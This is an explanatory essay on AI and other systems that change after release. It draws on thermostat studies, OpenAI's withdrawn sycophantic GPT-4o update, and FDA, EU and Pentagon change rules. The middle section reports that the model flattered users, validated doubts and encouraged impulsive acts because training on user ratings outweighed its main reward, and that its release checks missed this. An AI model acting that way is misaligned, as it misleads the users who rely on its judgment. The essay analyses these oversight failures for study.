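People are good at finding explanations for what a machine does, and there are more possible explanations when the machine learns. If a fixed thermostat behaves oddly, the likely causes are a fault or a wrong setting. If the thermostat learns, the user also has to consider what she did in the past few weeks.

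Many participants still found ways to work with the thermostat. Several corrected the schedule by hand or checked it regularly for strange entries. One erased the schedule after a week of playing with the dial and then changed the temperature at most three times a day, so that the thermostat would have only sensible examples to copy. He was teaching it, as the theory of assistance games predicts experienced users will. Another participant's thermostat was learning from several people who wanted different things. He set the schedule himself because he didn't want it to learn from his family, who he believed set the temperature too high or too low and forgot to change it when they went out.

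These workarounds made the device more useful, but they also required users to do some of the work that the learning was supposed to save. The study can't show whether the added usefulness was worth the effort, because it had no comparison group using the same thermostat with learning turned off.

### A year later, fewer people were checking

Yang, Newman and Forlizzi went back to nine of the households for *Making Sustainability Sustainable* (2014) and interviewed 15 people, who by then had owned their thermostats for 12 to 21 months. The schedules had mostly stabilized, and the thermostats made few further changes. Many couldn't remember when they had last looked at the schedule or the record of energy use, and only two explicitly said they still paid attention to the thermostat to save energy.

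When the researchers asked people to look at their current settings during the interview, participants in four of the nine households were surprised by what they found. One couple learned that their air conditioning had been running on a weekend when they were away, although their phone had shown the device in energy-saving mode when they left. Another couple believed that the thermostat knew what temperature they liked at each time of day, but one of their two devices had no schedule, even though its learning function was on. One man had left the energy-saving temperature at 80 degrees, which made his house cooler when he was away than his usual daytime setting of 85.

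By then the thermostats were fairly stable, but several owners still predicted their behavior wrongly because they had stopped checking what the devices did. One man said he had faith in his thermostat because it was computerized and fancy and lit up when he put his hand near it.

Cursor's measures would have missed this problem. The owners were content and had no complaints, and the settings they never looked at would have counted as settings they had chosen to keep. Yang and colleagues point out that the problems would probably have gone unnoticed without the interviews. In an interview, a researcher can find out what people believe about a machine they live with and compare that with its settings and records.

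Interviews are much weaker evidence of how common a problem is. The original participants were mostly well-off and comfortable with technology, and 18 of the 19 main users were men. Researchers found some of them because they had written publicly about their Nest. The studies also covered only an early version of one product. They show that a learning machine and its user can misread each other for months, but "four of nine" is a poor estimate of the share of all owners who would be surprised.

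### Three proposals for a machine that learns at home

Yang and Newman proposed exception flagging, which would let people mark an action as an exception. The father could have lowered the temperature for his daughter and told the device not to learn from it. The software would be simple to write, but people may not know that something is an exception when they do it. For example, a guest who plans to stay for a weekend may still be there in a month. It also isn't clear when to ask people about a possible exception later.

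Yang and Newman also wanted the device to give explanations a little at a time, during tasks the person was already doing. When someone turns the dial, for example, the display might show that the device will use the same temperature tomorrow. They called this incidental intelligibility. They had seen that people wanted to understand the learning only when something went wrong, so few would read a separate guide. The approach may suit a thermostat better than a coding agent, because one line of text can describe a change to tomorrow's temperature but not a change to thousands of weights.

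The third proposal, constrained engagement, is to ask for people's attention occasionally and make good use of it. People have to tell the system about guests and plans it can't detect, but they may soon own dozens of such devices, too many to look after. The follow-up study makes this proposal look both more necessary and more difficult, because people's attention faded within months even though they had liked the device and wanted to save energy.

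Yang and Newman didn't test any of the three. Exception flagging is the most clearly connected to the failures they observed, and it would apply just as well to an assistant that keeps notes. A traveler could mark a booking as "for work" before the assistant infers anything about her tastes.

### How user ratings helped make ChatGPT too agreeable

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a change in its behavior reached far more people than an experiment would.

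OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each trained and tested in advance, so the model didn't learn continuously. But users' reactions helped shape the April update. As OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs up and thumbs down that people give in ChatGPT.

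OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the model could give either of two answers to someone with a bad business plan.

| Answer | Main signal | User ratings | Total if ratings count for 10% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
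| Points out the flaw | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Both signals still score the two answers as they did before. Giving more weight to the ratings is enough to give praise the higher combined score, and training then makes praise more common. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* likewise describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in people's judgment without improving the answers.

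How much the ratings contributed is uncertain. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own. It called its explanation an early assessment and published no results from training the same update without the ratings. OpenAI also said memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. But the experiments described earlier with stored profiles and extracted memories found large effects in some models.

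### What the checks missed

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Results were generally good, but no release test measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | They did not stop the release |
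| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users | These users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought its behavior was slightly off |

The A/B test was unlikely to find the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to training. If a model learns to earn good ratings by flattering people, a test that counts good ratings will make it look better. Cursor's measures have some of the same weakness, though a programmer who keeps an edit has usually at least tried to use it, while someone who likes a compliment may have no reason to check it.

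The experts came closest to catching the sycophancy, but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for it, and they were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their doubts and the favorable numbers. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. This was slower than changing the prompt but a more complete fix, and it was possible because OpenAI had kept a working checkpoint of the old weights.

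A single incident like this is good evidence that a failure can get past a large company's checks, but it can't show how often updates go wrong. OpenAI's account is unusually informative about which warnings the company had and why it ignored them. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, had called OpenAI's first explanation relatively thin, but he compared the second to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025). Both explanations came from OpenAI, however. Flattery that affects millions of people is also fairly easy to spot, and the targeted encouragement in the simulated training on user ratings would have been much harder to notice.

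### The changes OpenAI promised

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, train the model away from sycophancy and give people more control over the model's personality. Long-term satisfaction should be a better guide than an immediate reaction, since some bad advice becomes apparent only with time. But it can still mislead, as the Nest owners were satisfied after a year partly because they hadn't looked at what their thermostats were doing.

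OpenAI made more specific promises about review in its second account. It said it would treat problems with a model's behavior, including its personality and reliability, as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B results looked good. It was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early and to give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.

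Giving testers the power to stop a release directly addresses what went wrong in April. But experts will sometimes object to changes that would have helped people, and a company that releases a version every five hours couldn't easily wait for them. Cursor's cycle depends on automatic tests, which can find only the problems that someone has thought to measure.

OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had said too little. People who had learned what to expect from ChatGPT therefore had no warning that its judgment of their ideas had become less reliable. The company promised to announce even subtle updates and to explain their known limitations. But a notice in April would probably not have mentioned sycophancy, because OpenAI had not yet recognized the problem.

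## Written rules for systems that change after release

OpenAI wrote its own new release rules and can change them. For many medical devices, weapons and other high-risk systems, governments decide which later changes need a new review. Officials have based these rules mostly on reasoning about risk, so the rules are better evidence of what regulators worry about than of what works.

### Approving a medical device's changes in advance

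The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them, and a company that significantly changes a device normally has to apply again. This requirement suits a redesigned hip implant better than a diagnostic program that its maker could improve every month. The FDA therefore lets companies submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The company can then make the changes described in the plan without a new marketing application, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains.

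FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts. The consultancy Innolitics reproduces an earlier version that describes them in more detail.

The description of modifications lists the specific changes the company intends to make. It should state whether the device will change automatically or only when someone installs an update, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The modification protocol covers the data for each change, the retraining method, the tests, the results the new version must achieve, and how users will learn of the change. In the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will limit the risks.

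A plan can cover only changes that are specific enough to test and that keep the device's intended use. A company has to file a new submission for any significant change the plan doesn't cover. Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the FDA widened the guidance from machine learning to AI in general but otherwise kept it close to the draft.

### A diagnostic aid that adjusts to one hospital

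Suppose a program gives each chest X-ray a score from 0 to 100 for signs of a collapsed lung and flags any image that scores above 50 for a radiologist to read first. One hospital treats many people with chronic lung disease, whose X-rays often set off false alarms. The company's plan lets the software move the cutoff anywhere between 40 and 60 every three months, using images that the hospital's radiologists have already read.

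The protocol requires a test on 1,000 other local images before each change. The program must flag at least 90 percent of the collapsed lungs, both overall and in each age group. Here are invented results for a proposed cutoff of 56.

| | Cutoff of 50 | Cutoff of 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs flagged, all patients | 94 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| Collapsed lungs flagged, patients over 80 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
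| False alarms | 180 of 900 | 108 of 900 |

The higher cutoff would give radiologists fewer false alarms. The program would flag 200 images instead of 274, and 46 percent of the flags would be right, up from 34 percent. The higher cutoff also passes the overall test. But with it, the program finds only 85 percent of the collapsed lungs in patients over 80, so the program has to keep the old cutoff.

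Without the rule about age groups, the change would have passed. Its compatibility score would also have looked excellent at 0.998, since the new version would still be right about 812 of the 814 images the old version got right. But both new errors are missed collapsed lungs in the oldest patients.

The test of the oldest group is also weak because it has only 20 cases. If the program finds 17 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62 to 97 percent. One hospital may need years to collect enough cases for a precise estimate, so a company that adjusts its device to each hospital has less data to test each adjustment.

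This plan would not cover moving the cutoff to 65 or retraining the whole network. If the company wanted the program to look for tumors as well, that would change the intended use and require a new submission. A local change also burdens people in a way that FDA's three parts don't directly measure. A radiologist who works at two hospitals could have to use two versions of the program that behave differently.

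### Feedback loops and foreseen changes in EU law

The radiologists' readings may depend on the program, because radiologists look at flagged images first and probably most carefully. Suppose the program misses six of 100 collapsed lungs and busy radiologists overlook three of those six. The hospital's records then contain 97 collapsed lungs, of which the program flagged 94. Its success rate appears to be 97 percent instead of 94, so the software may raise the cutoff. It would then miss more cases, and the records would become more misleading.

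The European Union's AI Act addresses such feedback loops in Article 15, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reprints in *Chapter III*. Companies that supply high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The Act lets the company choose the method. In the hospital, for example, the company could have radiologists read a random sample of images without seeing the program's flags.

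Before release, a high-risk system needs a conformity assessment to check whether it meets the Act's requirements. It needs a new assessment after any substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change after release that the original assessment didn't foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a learning system don't count as substantial if the company determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

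A program that ranks job applicants, for example, might adjust the weight it gives to each skill every month, within limits the company has documented and tested. If it also began to predict which applicants would soon quit, it would have a new purpose, and the company would have to assess it again.

This is close to FDA's approach, but FDA reviews the plan for a medical device, while the Act lets companies assess many high-risk systems themselves, including those for hiring. The company that wants its system to learn may therefore also decide whether the limits are adequate.

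The AI Act's introductory text, as published on the AI Act Explorer, describes monitoring after release as a key way to deal with risks from systems that continue to learn. Companies must also report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property and violations of fundamental rights. If a hiring manager could no longer tell which rankings to double-check, that would be a problem but not a serious incident under the Act. Most coding agents and personal assistants aren't high-risk systems under the Act, so these rules usually wouldn't apply to them.

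It is too early to judge these rules because the duties for high-risk systems haven't started. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks up the EU's July 2026 changes to the Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new start dates as December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

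### Retesting weapons

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires appropriate testing of any change made after a weapon's initial operational tests, to check that critical safety features haven't become worse. Testers also look for new "operating states", which the directive defines only as variables or vectors that reflect the system's status. For a weapon that shoots down drones, searching, tracking and firing might be three such states. Each new or revised state needs its own tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require retesting the whole system.

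The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives machine learning as an example of something that could change a weapon's operating state and require more testing. This is a sensible interpretation, since the directive's section on testing doesn't mention machine learning. However, a weapon could learn to classify more objects as drones while keeping the same three states. The broader rule about "any further changes" would probably cover that. If so, it's hard to see how a weapon could keep learning in the field, since every adjustment would have to wait for a test.

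Before the military fields a weapon that needs senior review, three senior officials must verify that tests have shown people can reprogram it fast enough to fix unintended behavior. If a later version's algorithms or targets differ enough to fall outside the earlier approval, the weapon needs a new review before development and another before use. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need.

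The directive may soon change. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War, 90 days to update it and required yearly reviews after that. It also required agencies to make sure that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.

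That would rule out a supplier replacing a model without notice. It's less clear how it applies to a system that changes through use, without anyone at the company deciding on the change. The same memorandum directed agencies to adopt the most advanced models faster, and what people had learned about one model might not apply to the next.

### Preparing people for the change

These rules mainly protect the machine's performance. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report for the US Air Force, focuses more on the people working with it. The committee warned that as an AI system learns, its human teammates' understanding of it can become outdated, so they may need further training. It also wanted testing to continue after release and to cover the person and the machine working together, because tests of the machine alone can miss problems in how the two interact.

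The report is a research agenda, and the committee presented much of this as work still to do. Its argument for retraining fits the simulated aircraft experiment, in which preparation helped people find a good strategy sooner. But the agent in that experiment never changed, and the committee didn't establish how often people would need retraining.

Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2019) gives designers more concrete advice. Three of its 18 guidelines bear directly on learning after release. Designers should personalize a product by learning from what users do, limit disruptive changes when the product updates or adapts, and tell users when it gains or changes capabilities. In one example of cautious adaptation, when a listener chose a song, a music service updated the list below it but left the list above it unchanged. Similarly,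 in the toolbar experiment, Word's menus stayed fixed while the toolbar changed.

The researchers began with more than 150 recommendations from academic and industry sources, combined those that overlapped, and tried out the resulting guidelines on existing products. They then asked 49 design practitioners to look for examples of each guideline being followed or violated in 20 popular products. Experts reviewed the revised wording. This is good evidence that designers can understand the guidelines and apply them to many kinds of product. It doesn't show that people work better with products that follow them, since the researchers didn't compare versions built with and without each feature.

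The guidelines on learning and caution are also in tension, and they give designers no way to measure when a change becomes disruptive. The compatibility score could provide one, especially the version tailored to a particular user. The guideline on notification doesn't specify which changes are important enough to announce. An assistant that saves a new note about its user every day would have to either announce every note, in which case people would soon ignore the announcements, or choose which notes matter.

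### Four ways to control what a system learns

These rules and the deployed systems suggest that a developer has four basic options: freeze the system, update it on a schedule, let it learn within preset bounds, or let it propose changes for a person to approve.

| Arrangement | What the user can rely on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen system | The model doesn't change, though its tools and data might | It keeps making mistakes that everyone already knows about |
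| Scheduled updates | Nothing changes between releases, and the developer can announce each one | Fixes have to wait, and many changes arrive together |
| Learning within preset bounds | Changes stay within limits that someone has tested | Someone has to foresee the useful changes and write tests for them |
| Approved changes | A person has seen each change before it takes effect | Reviewing takes time and delays good changes |

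A frozen system is the simplest to understand, but it can become less accurate if the world changes. If the hospital buys a new scanner that produces darker images, the same cutoff may miss more collapsed lungs. The doctors would then have to relearn when to trust the program, even though nobody had changed it.

Scheduled updates give people time to prepare. A hospital could train its staff for each update if updates came twice a year, but not if the program changed every few hours. If doctors find a dangerous error the week after a release, though, they shouldn't have to wait six months for a fix, so a schedule needs an exception for urgent fixes. Those fixes still have to be tested because they may introduce new errors.

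Small changes can add up even when each one stays within preset bounds. Suppose a plan allows each quarterly update to miss one more collapsed lung in every 100 than the version before it. A program that began by finding 94 of 100 could be down to 86 after two years, even though every update passed. The test needs a fixed minimum, as in the hospital example, or a comparison with the original version. Cursor's tests before each release of Composer set similar limits, but Cursor chooses them and can change them at any time.

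Bounds also tend to suit small, well-understood changes, such as moving a cutoff, where the limit is easy to specify. Listing in advance every acceptable note that a coding agent might write about a programmer is much harder, which makes human approval more attractive for that kind of learning.

A Pentagon policy from September 2026 requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record the models and versions they used. The policy covers AI that writes software in general, but the approval rule could also apply to an agent that proposes edits to its own instructions.

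Review sometimes delays useful corrections. Suppose a coding agent proposes ten changes to its own rules. Nine would each save its team half an hour per working day, and the tenth would cause 40 hours of repairs. A reviewer spends half an hour on each change and has a 60 percent chance of catching the bad one, so review prevents 24 hours of repairs on average.

The reading takes five hours, and the team loses another 4.5 hours for each day the nine good changes wait. With a two-day wait, the total is 14 hours and the review is clearly worthwhile. If the wait is longer than about four days, the team would be better off without the review. If the bad change would take only eight hours to repair, the review wouldn't justify even the reading time. Review therefore makes the most sense when mistakes take a long time to repair and reviewers are quick.

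Reviewers may also stop paying attention. The Nest owners rarely looked at their schedules after a year, and someone who has approved 200 harmless changes may not read the next one closely. Even a careful reviewer can miss a bad change that looks sensible in writing. The bug-fixing strategies that weakened one coding agent's refusals probably would have looked sensible too.

ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports on a September 2026 memo that requires commanders to weigh the risk of waiting to use a counter-drone system alongside the risk of using it. A military service can't repeat a safety review for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. When tests suggest the risk is low or manageable, officials can give temporary or conditional approval while others finish the paperwork.

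Temporary approval could also work for systems that learn, though the memo isn't about them. A coding agent could try a new rule for a week on a separate copy of the code, where its mistakes are easy to undo, while the rule waits for review. The team would get some of the benefit immediately, and the reviewer could judge the rule by a week of results as well as by its wording.
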